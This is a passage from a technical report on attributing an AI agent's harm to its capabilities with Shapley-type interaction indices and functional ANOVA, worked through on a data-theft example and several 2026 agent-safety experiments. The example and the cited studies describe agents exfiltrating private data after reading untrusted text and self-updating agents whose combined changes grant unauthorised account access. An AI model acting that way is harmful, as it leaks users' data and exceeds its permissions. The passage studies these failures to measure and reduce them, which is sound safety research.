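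Both games follow a smooth pattern with an exception for one-person teams, and Faith-Shap recovers the pattern by giving the exception little weight. It predicts an output of 0.95 for a person working alone, who actually produces nothing. That works well for someone interested in typical teams. But a developer who asks whether a capability is harmful by itself needs the correct value for a team of one, which Shapley-Taylor gives.

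On real data, Tsai and colleagues explained the language model BERT's predictions of sentiment in film reviews. The strongest pair in one review was "Never forgot", with an interaction of +0.818, although each word alone had a negative score. Faith-Shap, Shapley-Taylor and the Shapley interaction index produced similar pairs. Tsai and colleagues considered only Faith-Shap's single-word scores meaningful, but they had no correct answer to test them against.

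They also measured how many model evaluations each index needed to bring the average squared error of its pair entries below 0.001. On the reviews, Faith-Shap needed about 890, Shapley-Taylor 2,780 and the Shapley interaction index 3,960. This was partly a comparison of estimation methods, since they used regression for Faith-Shap and random orderings for the other two. *KernelSHAP-IQ* later provided a regression method for the Shapley interaction index, and this method also outperformed sampling on several benchmarks.

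Later software has made Faith-Shap easier to compute. *TT-FSI* calculates it exactly for 20 players in under ten seconds, but it first needs the values of all of the roughly one million coalitions. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) instead fits decision trees to a sample of coalitions and computes interaction indices from the trees.

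Muschalik and colleagues found that adding pairwise interactions to the Shapley values greatly improved the fit in their machine-learning benchmarks, and that Faith-Shap's fit improved with each higher order of interaction. They still suggest the n-Shapley values as a default, and warn that users can misinterpret interactions if they choose the wrong index for their application.

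## Functional ANOVA

Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap divide the difference in harm between an agent with every capability and an agent with none. Functional ANOVA (analysis of variance) instead starts from the average harm over many configurations and describes how the harm in each configuration differs from it. Wassily Hoeffding introduced the decomposition in 1948.

### The decomposition

The analyst first assigns a probability to each configuration. In the simplest case, each capability i is on with probability pᵢ, independently of the others. The probabilities might describe an experiment that tests every configuration equally often (pᵢ = 1/2) or the agents a company has deployed.

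Let xᵢ be 1 if capability i is on and 0 if it is off. The harm in configuration x is a sum of components, one for each set of capabilities:

v(x) = f_∅ + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼₖ(xᵢ, xⱼ, xₖ) + …

*Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks* (2026) writes out the construction for three factors:

1. f_∅ is the mean harm over all configurations.
2. fᵢ(xᵢ) is the mean harm when capability i is in state xᵢ, minus f_∅.
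3. fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ) is the mean harm when i and j are in those states, minus f_∅, fᵢ and fⱼ.
4. The triple component is whatever remains.

Every component except f_∅ averages to zero. A component also has a value when its capabilities are off, which a Harsanyi dividend does not.

In the data-theft example with each capability on half the time, the mean harm is 1/8. It rises to 1/4 when the agent can read private data (P), so f_P is +1/8 when P is on and −1/8 when it is off. When the agent can also read untrusted text (U), the mean harm is 1/2. Subtracting the overall mean and the two single-capability components, which total 3/8, leaves a pair component of 1/8. With all three capabilities on, the harm is 1 and the triple component is 1 − 7/8 = 1/8. Every component has size 1/8 and is negative when an odd number of its members are off. The eight terms add up to 1 when all three capabilities are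 on. In any other configuration, four terms are positive and four are negative, so they add up to 0.

### Variance shares and Sobol' indices

If the capabilities are independent, the components are orthogonal, meaning that the product of any two averages to zero. The variance of the harm is then the sum of the components' variances, σ_S². In the example, each of the seven variances is 1/64, so single capabilities account for 3/7 of the total variance, pairs for 3/7 and the triple for 1/7.

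Sobol' indices, which the mathematician Ilya Sobol' developed for analysing computer models, add up these variances for a set of capabilities S. Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory*, list two of them and a related measure:

- The closed index adds σ_T² for every non-empty set T inside S.
- The total index adds σ_T² for every T that shares at least one member with S.
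- The superset measure adds σ_T² for every T that contains all of S.

For P, the closed index is 1/7 of the variance, which is the average reduction from learning whether an agent can read private data. The total index is 4/7, which is the average variance left after learning everything else about the agent. The difference comes from interactions between P and the other capabilities.

Variances are squares, so they don't show whether an interaction is positive or negative. Suppose harm requires two capabilities, each independently on half the time. Each capability accounts for 1/3 of the variance, and their interaction accounts for the other 1/3. The shares are the same if either capability alone is enough to cause harm, even though the interaction is then negative instead of positive.

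Functional ANOVA also works for factors with more than two settings, such as the choice of host model. The SCR-Bench experiment described earlier measured the harm rate of nine host models with each combination of two skills, for a total of 36 configurations. If these are equally likely, the three single factors account for 45% of the variance, their pairs for 41%, and the triple for 13%. These shares are close to the 3/7, 3/7 and 1/7 of the idealised data theft. But when the baseline is Claude Opus 4.5 with neither skill, the three-way interaction accounts for nearly all of the harm with DeepSeek-V4 and both skills. The triple can therefore have a small share of the variance even when the harm almost always needs all three factors.

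### Two-level factorial experiments

In a full factorial experiment where each factor is either on or off, the effect of a factor is the mean outcome with it on minus the mean outcome with it off. By the usual convention, the interaction of two factors is half the difference between one factor's effect when the other is on and its effect when the other is off. With n factors, the effect for a set S of one or more factors is a signed sum of all 2^n outcomes, divided by 2^(n − 1). An outcome has a plus sign if an even number of S's members are off, and a minus sign otherwise.

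The Banzhaf interaction index, which averages a set's discrete derivative over all coalitions of the other players, uses the same signed sum. It differs only in dividing by 2^(n − |S|), according to a formula in Marichal and Mathonet (2010), in *Weighted Banzhaf power and interaction indexes through weighted approximations of games*. For a set of k capabilities,

factorial effect = Banzhaf interaction / 2^(k − 1).

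The functional ANOVA component for k capabilities, evaluated with all k on, is half their factorial effect, which also follows from *Influence and interaction indexes for pseudo-Boolean functions* (Marichal and Mathonet, 2012). In the data-theft example, the Banzhaf interactions are 1/4 for a single capability, 1/2 for a pair and 1 for the triple. The factorial effects are all 1/4 and the components all 1/8. Standard software for factorial experiments can therefore compute Banzhaf interactions for an agent.

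Functional ANOVA does not require either setting of a factor to mean "off". *EO-Agents* (2026) describes a pipeline in which three agents filter, generate and judge research hypotheses. The experiment assigned either GPT-5.2 or Claude Sonnet 4.6 to each role and ran all eight combinations. Swapping the two models' labels would change the signs of some effects but not their sizes, whereas Harsanyi dividends would depend on which model counted as "off". The balanced effects are therefore useful for host models, which have no natural off state.

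When the capabilities are on with other probabilities, Marichal and Mathonet's 2010 paper gives the general form:

f_S(x) = I_p(S) × Π (xᵢ − pᵢ), with i running over S;

I_p(S) = Σ d(T) × Π pⱼ, where the sum is over all sets T that contain S, and the product is over the members j of T that are not in S.

Here d(T) is the Harsanyi dividend, and I_p(S) is the average discrete derivative of S over the chosen distribution. I_p(S) equals the dividend d(S) when p = 0 for every capability, and the Banzhaf interaction when p = 1/2. Averaging I_p(S) over all values of a common p from 0 to 1 gives the older Shapley interaction index. In the data-theft example, the interaction between reading private data and sending data out (O) is p, the probability that the agent also reads untrusted text.

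### When data theft looks like single effects

The variance shares depend heavily on how common the capabilities are. The table shows the same data-theft example under three distributions.

| Each capability on | Mean harm | Single effects | Pair effects | Triple effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of the time | 0.1% | 2.7% | 24.3% | 73.0% |
| 50% of the time | 12.5% | 42.9% | 42.9% | 14.3% |
| 90% of the time | 72.9% | 89.7% | 10.0% | 0.4% |

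At 90%, most agents have all three capabilities, 24.3% lack exactly one, and only 2.8% lack more than one. A harmless agent therefore usually lacks just one capability, and removing any one of the three reduces the harm from 1 to 0. Single effects describe this well. Added to the mean, they predict a theft rate of 0.97 with all three capabilities on and 0.16 with one off. They predict an impossible −0.65 with two off, but such agents are too rare to affect the variance much.

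A large share for single effects therefore means that adding up one number per capability predicts the harm of a randomly chosen agent quite well, even if no capability is harmful by itself. Marichal and Mathonet prove that the shares up to order k add up to the R² of the best approximation of that order. With each capability on half the time, singles and pairs reach an R² of 6/7, or 0.86, compared with 0.81 for Faith-Shap on the same equally weighted configurations. But the ANOVA approximation predicts 7/8 for the full agent and 1/8 for the bare one, where the true values are 1 and 0. Faith-Shap gets both right because it is efficient.

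Redundancy has the opposite pattern. If either of two outgoing channels is enough for theft and each is on 90% of the time, the interaction between them accounts for 82% of the variance. Removing one channel usually doesn't prevent theft, because the other is still there. When capabilities are this common, a harm that needs both of them looks like two single effects, while a harm that needs only one of them looks like an interaction.

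A pair share of zero can also mislead. For the earlier agent, where any two of three capabilities are enough for harm, single effects account for 75% of the variance at p = 1/2 and the triple interaction accounts for 25%. The pairs account for none because their positive and negative interactions cancel.

A capability also has to vary between agents to have a share of the variance. Suppose P and O are each on half the time, but 99% of agents read untrusted text (U). The single effect of U then accounts for 0.3% of the variance, and its total index is only 1.3%, although no theft is possible without U. Both figures are small because the variance split shows which capabilities account for the differences between agents, and these agents hardly differ in U.

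Variance shares are even smaller when the analysis uses individual runs instead of harm rates, because the outcome of each run is partly chance. If a capability that is on half the time raises harm from 5% to 15% of runs, it explains less than 3% of the variance between runs.

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) analysed 60,112 binary safety outcomes. The scaffold, the code that organises a model's work, explained about 0.5% of the variance, while the choice of benchmark explained 15.1%. Yet changing the scaffold shifted DeepSeek's safety rate on the TruthfulQA benchmark by as much as 47.5 percentage points. The three-way interaction of model, scaffold and benchmark explained about 0.8% of the variance, more than the scaffold did by itself. A developer who saw only the 0.5% might wrongly conclude that the scaffold was irrelevant to their agent.

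### A common framework

Fumagalli and colleagues use functional ANOVA to organise many methods for explaining machine-learning models. After deciding what to explain, such as one prediction or the variance of all predictions, the analyst has two main choices left to make.

Methods differ in how they treat absent features. A baseline method sets them to fixed values, such as "off". A marginal method averages over their overall distribution, ignoring the values of the present features. A conditional method averages over their distribution given those values. Marginal and conditional methods agree when the features are independent.

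The other choice is how much of the higher-order effects to include. A pure effect excludes them by measuring a feature with all others absent. A full effect measures the feature with all others present, so it includes every interaction that involves the feature. A partial effect, such as the Shapley value, includes a share of each interaction.

For an agent with all three data-theft capabilities on, the effect of P is as follows.

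| Treatment of absent capabilities | Pure | Partial (Shapley) | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off (baseline) | 0 | 0.333 | 1 |
| On 50% of the time (marginal) | 0.125 | 0.292 | 0.5 |
| On 90% of the time (marginal) | 0.081 | 0.090 | 0.1 |

All nine numbers are correct, but they measure different things. The baseline row compares the agent with one that has no capabilities. The last row compares it with a typical agent, which already has a 72.9% theft rate, so there is little extra harm to divide. Horovicz tested AgentSHAP by removing one tool from the complete agent, which measured a full effect, whereas the scores were partial effects.

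In this framework, Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap are baseline methods that report partial interactions. This classification is slightly too coarse for Shapley-Taylor, because its entries below the top order are Harsanyi dividends, which are pure effects in the framework.

Either index can also use a marginal value function. If each absent capability is on half the time, Shapley-Taylor at order 2 gives 1/8 to each single capability and 1/6 to each pair, instead of 0 and 1/3. These values sum to 7/8, which is the full agent's harm minus the average harm. An analyst who reports a Shapley-Taylor result therefore needs to state both the order and how they treated absent capabilities.

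*GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues, 2026) builds on this framework. Two methods that explain the same behaviour and measure the same type of influence can disagree only because they treat interactions or dependence between features differently. *GRANITE* splits the data into regions where this disagreement is small. For data theft, one could analyse agents with and without untrusted text separately. Every method would give P and O no effect in the agents without untrusted text. P and O would still interact in the other agents, so splitting on one capability wouldn't remove all the disagreement.

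### Capabilities that are installed together

The capabilities of deployed agents are rarely independent. An email tool, for example, often gives an agent both private data and a way to send it out. Suppose 40% of a company's agents have both P and O, 40% have neither, 10% have only P and 10% have only O.

Suppose first that harm depends on O alone, because the agents email the wrong people. The mean harm is then 0.8 among agents with P and 0.2 among those without, because P and O usually occur together. A conditional decomposition therefore gives P a component of ±0.3, although P has no effect on harm, and adds a pair component of the opposite sign to cancel this error. The variances of the O, P and pair components are 100%, 36% and 36% of the total variance. They add up to 172% because the components are no longer orthogonal.

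A marginal decomposition avoids this error and gives P no effect. Hiabu, Meyer and Wright (2023) prove in *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition* that this decomposition is unique even when the features are dependent, and that splitting each component equally among its features gives the Shapley values of the marginal game. They also show how one number per feature can mislead. In one example, a feature has a main effect of +0.4 and its half of an interaction is −0.4, so its Shapley value is 0. Marginal components can still be correlated, so their variances need not add up to the total variance.

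The statistician Giles Hooker proposed a generalised functional ANOVA in 2007. It requires each component to be uncorrelated with every function of a smaller subset of its capabilities. The pair component for P and O therefore can't contain anything that P or O could explain alone, but the two single components may be correlated with each other.

If the company's agents always read untrusted text, theft needs both P and O. Hooker's decomposition then gives a mean of 0.4, single components of ±0.25, and a pair component of +0.1 when P and O are in the same state and −0.4 when they differ. Each single component accounts for 26% of the variance, and the pair component for 17%. The remaining 31% is covariance between the single components, which belongs to neither capability alone. If P and O were independent and each on half the time, each of the three components would account for a third of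 the variance.

Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs Models*, give explicit building blocks for this decomposition when every factor has a finite number of settings, which includes on/off capabilities. For two capabilities with interaction I, their construction reduces to

f_PO(x) = ± I / [ π(x) × Σ 1/π(y) ],

where π(x) is the probability of configuration x and the sum runs over all four configurations. The sign is positive when both capabilities are on or both are off. The variance of this component is I² / Σ 1/π(y), which shrinks towards zero if any of the four configurations becomes rare. If agents with only P and agents with only O each made up 1% of the total, and the rest were equally divided, the pair's share would fall from 17% to 2%. The interaction itself would still be 1.

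The decomposition is unique only if every configuration can occur. If P and O are always installed together, one can attribute the harm to either and fit the data equally well. If they never occur together, single effects fit the data perfectly without an interaction term. For example, a company that forbids combining database access with external email could not tell from its records whether the combination is dangerous.

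When several decompositions fit, Ferrere and colleagues' algorithm tries single effects first, then pairs, and so on. This gives simpler explanations, but it also favours single capabilities whenever the data are ambiguous. Single effects alone reproduced a model's predictions almost perfectly on a dataset of mushrooms, but had an R² of only 0.003 on a dataset of poker hands, where the result depends on combinations of cards.

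*Generalized Functional ANOVA* (Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to continuous inputs. Earlier work had shown that Hooker's decomposition exists and is unique under suitable conditions. This paper gives an explicit set of functions for building each component and proves that every function with finite variance has exactly one stable representation in terms of them. Estimating the decomposition then becomes a regression problem. The proof requires the inputs to lie in a bounded box, with a probability density that stays above some positive constant throughout the box. It therefore doesn't cover on/off capabilities, but it could apply to continuous settings such as an agent's spending limit.

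Unlike analysts of deployment records, experimenters can run combinations of capabilities that no customer uses. Once they have measured the harm rate for all 2^n combinations, they can compute the decomposition for any distribution of capabilities without running the agent again.

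## The indices compared on one complete agent experiment

*More Is Not Always Better* tested all 32 combinations of five components in a working agent and published every score for its main setting, so anyone can compute all the indices from the same data. It measured task performance rather than harm, so the data can be used to test the methods but not to determine which components are dangerous.

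Each component was a block of text in the agent's prompt:

- Planning: instructions to plan the search for information before each action.
- Tool use: commands for searching, looking up a keyword and submitting an answer.
- Memory: instructions to keep track of confirmed facts and missing information.
- Structured reasoning: a fixed format for evidence, gaps and the next step.
- Reflection: instructions to assess progress after each observation.

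In the main setting, Llama-3.1-8B answered 100 questions from HotpotQA, a benchmark that requires combining facts from several documents. The score, F1, measures from 0 to 1 how much the words in the agent's answer overlap with those in the correct answer. The study also ran the combinations on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and on the larger Llama-3.1-70B. It repeated 16 combinations with ten random seeds in the main setting, but most of its other results come from a single seed.

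### Shapley values and the additive model

The study's Shapley values for Llama-3.1-8B are as follows.

| Component | HotpotQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Tool use | +0.177 | +0.194 |
| Structured reasoning | +0.028 | +0.023 |
| Reflection | +0.004 | +0.065 |
| Memory | −0.016 | +0.015 |
| Planning | −0.029 | −0.057 |

On HotpotQA, the agent scored 0.047 with no components and 0.210 with all five. The Shapley values divide this difference of 0.163 among the components. Tool use has a value above 0.163 because planning and memory have negative values. Adding tool use raised the score in all 16 combinations of the other components, while adding planning lowered it in 15 of 16. Over ten seeds, an agent with tools alone averaged 0.233 and the full agent 0.177. The study calls any such loss from an added component "cross-component interference".

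The study then fitted two regressions to the 32 HotpotQA scores. The main-effects model has a constant and one coefficient per component, and its R² is 0.916. Adding a term for each of the ten pairs raises this only to 0.937. In leave-one-out cross-validation, which predicts each score from a model fitted to the other 31, the main-effects model has the higher R², at 0.872 against 0.748 for the model with pair terms. The study concludes that practitioners can assess the value of each component independently.

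That is too strong. In a balanced experiment like this one, leave-one-out validation multiplies the unexplained variance by a factor that depends only on the number of coefficients. The factor is about 1.5 for the main-effects model, which has 6 coefficients, and 4 for the pairwise model, which has 16. To predict better than the main-effects model, the pairwise model would have had to cut the unexplained share from 8.4% to about 3.2%. It didn't, which shows that ten pair terms are too many to estimate from 32 scores, but one or two of the interactions could still be real.

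The high R² also comes mostly from one component, tool use. In a functional ANOVA of the 32 scores, the single effect of tool use accounts for 86% of the variance, the other four single effects for 5%, the pairs for 2% and larger interactions for 6%. A developer who has already decided to give the agent tools is choosing among the 16 agents that have them, and an additive model of the other four components explains only 37% of the variance among those agents.

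### Sign reversals and greedy selection

Some components help in one combination and hurt in another. Adding structured reasoning to tools alone lowers the score from 0.284 to 0.217, but adding it to planning, tools and reflection raises the score from 0.160 to 0.254. The study made 325 comparisons between the effect of adding a component to a smaller set and the effect of adding it to a larger set that includes the smaller one. The effect was greater in the larger set in 183 of them. In 18 of the 20 comparisons with the largest gaps, the component went from harmful to helpful.

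The evidence for these reversals is weak. None of the 20 is significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. The example above also looks like luck, because the combination that scored 0.254 averaged only 0.170 over ten seeds.

Greedy selection switches on whichever component helps most, then the next, and stops when no addition helps. On the study's GSM8K scores, it would start with tools alone (accuracy 0.220), add reflection (0.330), then add reasoning and reach the best combination (0.430). It also finds the best score on HotpotQA with both Llama models. The study cites the reversals as a reason to distrust greedy selection, but it wrongly states that the method stops at tools alone on GSM8K.

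Greedy selection would fail on a harm like data theft because no single capability adds harm to a bare agent. The search would stop at the first step and never reach the dangerous combination of three capabilities.

### One triple in four contexts

The study singles out the interaction of tool use, structured reasoning and reflection. With planning and memory off, the triple's discrete derivative is

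0.271 − 0.217 − 0.212 − 0.054 + 0.284 + 0.099 + 0.050 − 0.047 = +0.174.

The study gives +0.175, presumably from unrounded scores. Adding either reasoning or reflection to the agent with tools lowers its score by about 0.07. If those losses added up, the agent with all three capabilities would score 0.145, but it scores 0.271.

The same calculation is possible with planning on, with memory on, and with both on. Each index is a weighted average of the four results. The table gives the weights at order 3.

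| Other components on | Triple interaction | Shapley-Taylor | Shapley interaction | Faith-Shap | Banzhaf |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +0.174 | 3/5 | 1/3 | 2/7 | 1/4 |
| Planning | +0.163 | 3/20 | 1/6 | 3/14 | 1/4 |
| Memory | −0.003 | 3/20 | 1/6 | 3/14 | 1/4 |
| Planning and memory | +0.057 | 1/10 | 1/3 | 2/7 | 1/4 |
| Weighted average | – | 0.134 | 0.104 | 0.100 | 0.098 |

For example, the Shapley-Taylor entry is 0.6 × 0.174 + 0.15 × (0.163 − 0.003) + 0.1 × 0.057 = 0.134. It is the highest of the four because the Shapley-Taylor index gives the most weight to the agent with no other capabilities turned on, where the interaction is largest.

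The values differ by up to 0.177 across the four contexts, about five times the largest difference between the four indices, 0.036. A developer whose agent has memory but no planning would learn more from the −0.003 for that context than from any of the averages.

The order also matters more here than the choice of index. At order 4, Shapley-Taylor gives the triple its full dividend of 0.174, and Faith-Shap gives it 0.159. Adding memory to the triple produces a set with a dividend of −0.177, which cancels the triple's dividend almost exactly. At order 3, the triple's entry includes part of this negative dividend.

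Functional ANOVA makes the triple look small because, when each component is on half the time, the triple's term is one eighth of its Banzhaf interaction, or 0.012. The term accounts for 2% of the variance, but that is about as much as all ten pairs together.

The choice of index can change the sign of a single component's entry. At order 3, memory's entry is +0.028 in Shapley-Taylor and +0.014 in Faith-Shap, but −0.016 in the Shapley interaction index and −0.019 in the Banzhaf index. The difference again comes from context. Shapley-Taylor measures only the effect of adding memory to the bare agent, which raises the score from 0.047 to 0.075, but memory lowers the score in 13 of the 16 possible contexts.

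### Sampling error

The study's 95% confidence interval for the first figure in the table runs from +0.004 to +0.352. This interval is almost ten times as wide as the gap between the highest and lowest index, and twice as wide as the gap between contexts. If the other contexts are about as noisy, the data can't even establish that memory removes the interaction.

The interval may also be too optimistic. It reflects variation between the 100 questions within one seed. The study also describes this interaction as the largest in its data, and the largest of many noisy estimates is usually an overestimate. With tools on, the interaction between reasoning and reflection was +0.126 in the single seed but averaged +0.045 over ten seeds, which also suggests an overestimate. If the scores without tools stayed the same, the triple's interaction would fall from 0.174 to 0.093.

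With Llama-3.1-70B, the interaction changes sign. Its values in the four contexts, in the table's order, are −0.054, +0.043, −0.104 and −0.077, and all four indices lie between −0.048 and −0.054. On GSM8K, the triple's dividend for the smaller model is about +0.01. The four indices are close to one another for each host model, but they have opposite signs for the two models. This comparison also rests on one seed per model, and more seeds would have improved the analysis far more than a better index.

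Alzahrani (2026), in *Verify Claims, Not Scores*, ran into the same difficulty in another complete experiment, on an investment agent that contains no language model. One part of the agent generated scenarios of future returns, and Alzahrani replaced three of that part's outputs with clean historical data, in all eight combinations. Replacing all three raised the Sharpe ratio, a measure of return relative to risk, by 0.218. The pair entries of an order-2 Shapley-Taylor index made up 55% of this gain, but with six seeds the interval for that share included zero. Alzahrani recorded the interaction as unresolved.

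### What the components changed

The tool-use text also contained the command for submitting an answer. Agents without this text averaged 0.043 and agents with it averaged 0.204, and some of that difference may come from the command rather than the search tools. The study includes this caveat for the Shapley value of tool use, but it also applies to the interactions. If an agent can hardly score without the command, reasoning and reflection can make little difference until tool use is on, so any effect they have will look like an interaction with tools. A cleaner experiment would include the submission command in every configuration and vary only the search commands.

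*Safety Under Scaffolding* found a similar problem in a safety experiment. One of its scaffolds split each question into parts for separate model calls and usually dropped the multiple-choice options. Measured safety fell by 7.3 percentage points overall, but on the same sycophancy questions it fell by 16.8 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and rose by 18.8 for Llama 4. Question format alone can change these scores by 5 to 20 points, so part of the scaffold's measured effect comes from the change in format.

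The wording and order of the prompt also affected the results. When *More Is Not Always Better* rephrased the components in three ways, tools alone beat the full agent each time, by 3%, 20% and 13%. But the rankings of six configurations agreed only weakly between versions, with correlations of 0.14 to 0.49. In a preliminary test, changing the order of the text blocks for planning and tools changed the score by as much as 62%. An experimenter therefore has to fix the order of the components or average the results over several orders.

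To check whether longer prompts caused the interference, the study replaced components with meaningless text of the same length. Agents with two real components scored 0.198 and agents with padding scored 0.031. This comparison doesn't settle the question, because the padded agents scored no better than agents without tools and so probably lacked the tool instructions. A better control would add the padding to an agent that has tools.

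Most of the evidence comes from models much smaller than those in current agents. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.396 with tools alone and 0.398 with everything, a difference well within the noise. The study tested only eight combinations on it, too few for the indices above. It interprets the result as saturation, meaning that a capable model doesn't need the extra instructions and isn't harmed by them. That may be true of prompt text, but it wouldn't follow for permissions, because even a more capable host model can't read a database without access to it.

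### Complete experiments on harm

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution*, ran complete three-way experiments with harm as the outcome. They studied agents that update their own memory, prompts, skills and tools between tasks, and no attacker wrote any of the updates they tested. Updates that are harmless alone can cause harm together. In their illustration, a change to the prompt adds Bob to a group that may use the stored bank accounts, and a change to memory adds an account to the store. Together, the changes give Bob access to that account.

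For each triple of updates, they ran all eight on/off configurations with Qwen3-32B as the host model. They kept a triple only if the agent stayed safe and did its task in all seven configurations with at least one update off. In AgentDojo's simulated bank, 15 of the 138 remaining triples were unsafe with all three updates on. In Agent Security Bench, which covers ten kinds of agent, 3 of 578 were unsafe.

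Each of these 18 cases has the same value function as the data-theft example. With everything on, harm averages 15/138, or 0.109, over the AgentDojo triples. With only three players, every index above assigns this whole amount to the triple at order 3, so the choice of index makes no difference.

The selection rule discarded 402 of the 540 AgentDojo triples, including any in which one or two updates already caused harm. The experiment therefore shows that three-way harms occur without an attacker, but not what share of all harm they make up. Zhang and colleagues say they were not trying to estimate how common the failures are in deployed systems.

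The 15 cases are also not independent. All the AgentDojo triples combined the same memory and tool updates with one of nine prompt updates, and were run on 60 variants of one refund request. Chance could also produce some cases. Suppose an agent breaks a rule in 1% of runs whatever updates it has, and the experimenter runs each configuration once. About 1% of the triples that pass the filter would then look like pure three-way failures. The rate of 3 in 578 (0.5%) is no higher than that, although 15 in 138 (11%) is far above it.

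Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Before Retrieval Begins*, switched parts of a harmful request on and off instead of capabilities. They divided each of 147 requests into a topic, an operation (such as explaining how to produce something) and a detail such as "step by step". They tested all eight combinations on seven host models and recorded whether the agent called a tool to fetch a relevant web page. On average, neutralising the operation changed the call rate by 19 percentage points, compared with 8 for the topic and 7 for the detail. The effect of the operation ranged from −6.1 points for Mistral-7B to 40.1 for Llama-3.2-3B.

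Tool calls are an imperfect measure of harm, and an attribution based on them would miss most of the harm in Mistral-7B's responses. The model called the tool for only 7.8% of the full set of harmful requests, but 67.2% of its responses were harmful overall because it answered many of the other requests harmfully from its own knowledge.

CCL-Bench, from *Unsafe Only in Combination*, is the closest design to the trifecta. It turns existing agent security tests into matched versions that differ in which capabilities are present, to estimate how far the joint risk of untrusted text, private data and outgoing channels exceeds their separate risks.

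## What it means to switch a capability off

In an attribution, "baseline" refers to two separate choices. The first is what replaces a capability that is switched off, which could be nothing, a tool that only returns errors, or a weaker version of the capability. The second is the configuration from which the analyst measures effects. The analyst can add capabilities to a bare agent, remove them from the full agent, or average over all the configurations in between. Either choice can change the attribution for the same agent.

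### What takes the place of a missing capability

The simplest way to switch a capability off is to delete its tool from the list that the host model receives. This also changes the prompt, which may alter the host model's plan from the first step onward. A stub avoids this by leaving the tool on the list but returning an error whenever the host model calls it. The result then depends partly on how the host model reacts to errors.

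Suppose an agent with email and web requests steals data in 40% of runs, always by email. If email is deleted, the host model plans to use web requests instead and steals data in 30% of runs. If email is replaced with a stub that returns an error, the agent tries it and usually gives up, so it steals data in only 10% of runs. Deleting email therefore prevents theft in 10% of runs, while stubbing it prevents theft in 30%. The first figure is right for a developer who ships the agent without an email tool, and the second for an administrator who revokes the permission to send. A stub also records attempted thefts by email, which still occur in 40% of runs.

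Deleting a part can stop an agent from working at all, which also prevents the harm, so any part the agent needs to run receives a share of the harm. If the data theft also required a component that passes tool results to the host model, the harm would require four players, each with a Shapley value of 1/4. This attribution is correct, but it doesn't help the developer, because removing the component would also end all useful work. The 32-combination experiment had a milder form of this problem because its tool-use text included the command for submitting an answer.

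Replacing a capability with a weaker version, such as read-only access to a database or an email tool that can write only to trusted recipients, keeps the agent running. The measured effect is then the difference between the two versions, so it depends on the substitute. It can be close to zero for a dangerous capability if the weaker version can still cause the harm.

Removing a skill by training has the most side effects. Li and colleagues' experiments on reasoning and tool use showed that the experimenter has to compare separately trained models, which may differ in much more than the missing skill. Training runs with the same data can also produce different models by chance, so a reliable comparison needs several runs per configuration. A model that never learned to search may also have learned to manage without searching, unlike a model that has just lost its search tool.

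### Removal and replacement in teams of agents

*Agents That Matter* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of switching an agent off in the same systems. The players were whole agents in teams of four to six, and the outcome was task success, not harm. The benchmarks covered crafting in a Minecraft-like game (PlanCraft), office work (WorkBench), document research (BrowseComp-Plus) and programming (LiveCodeBench). Some teams had an orchestrator, an agent that assigns the work and writes the final answer. The main experiments used GPT-5.4 as the host model.

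Removing an agent lowered success in 91% of cases, as measured by Shapley values. Switching the agent's model to GPT-OSS-120B typically had about half as large an effect, and it raised success in 46% of cases. The contrast was greatest for the orchestrator. Removing it lowered success by 16 to 34 percentage points, more than removing any other agent in the same team, but switching its model changed success by only −4 to +3 points.

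The same difference appeared in a test closer to harm. In a team of agents that gives medical advice, replacing the models of three agents raised the score on medical ethics questions by 4 points and left diagnostic accuracy unchanged. When Lu and colleagues instead removed three agents, the ethics score fell by 4.6 points.

An attribution is most useful when the way it switches a capability off matches the change the developer is considering. Lu and colleagues tested this by choosing one agent and improving its prompt. Success averaged 44.2% when they chose by the effect of removing each agent, and 48.0% when they chose by the effect of improving each prompt.

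### Imagined removal

Running every configuration is expensive, so some researchers ask a language model to read what the full team did and estimate whether it would have succeeded without a given agent. On PlanCraft, this cost about $7 for all the coalitions of a team, compared with $264 for actually removing the agents.

The estimates were poor. On PlanCraft, the judges disagreed with the real runs in 30% to 52% of cases, mostly by predicting success where the reduced team failed. The table shows how well two judges' estimates matched the measured success rates of all coalitions. A negative R² means the estimates were less accurate than a constant guess.

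| Team structure on PlanCraft | R², GPT-5-mini | R², GPT-5.4 | Rank correlation, GPT-5-mini | Rank correlation, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No communication | 0.38 | −17.90 | 0.47 | 0.18 |
| Agents talk to each other | 0.78 | −10.21 | 0.72 | 0.56 |
| Orchestrator | −15.61 | −39.48 | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| Orchestrator, and agents talk to each other | −2.16 | −7.79 | −0.08 | −0.06 |

The stronger model was the worse judge. Giving the judge a rubric, asking it to revise its answer or taking a majority vote didn't solve the problem. The rankings were sometimes better than you would expect from the R². When Lu and colleagues repeated the real removals, the rank correlation between the two sets of results was 0.76 to 0.86, so a correlation of 0.74 is nearly as high as chance variation allows. But a ranking isn't enough to calculate the indices in earlier sections, which add and subtract the harm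 rates themselves.

The judges did best on LiveCodeBench when the agents worked separately, with an R² of 0.79 to 0.96. Only one agent, the Coder, could write to the solution, so no team could succeed without it. Even this obvious case became harder once the agents communicated, and the judges often predicted success for teams without a Coder.

For a data theft, a judge would have to predict whether a host model without email would have tried a web request instead. If the judge overestimated how often the agent would find another way, as it did for task success, email's share of the harm would be too small. Lu and colleagues didn't test harm, so we don't know in which direction a judge would err.

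*Agent That Matters*, an earlier version of the study, also found that imagined removal was not a faithful substitute for real removal. It tested MetaGPT, a simulated software company, on two programming benchmarks. Imagined removal used more tokens in these tests, so it doesn't always save tokens.

### Leave-one-out

Leave-one-out still runs real agents but needs only n + 1 configurations instead of 2^n. It removes each player from the full system in turn, and player i's score is v(N) − v(N \ {i}).

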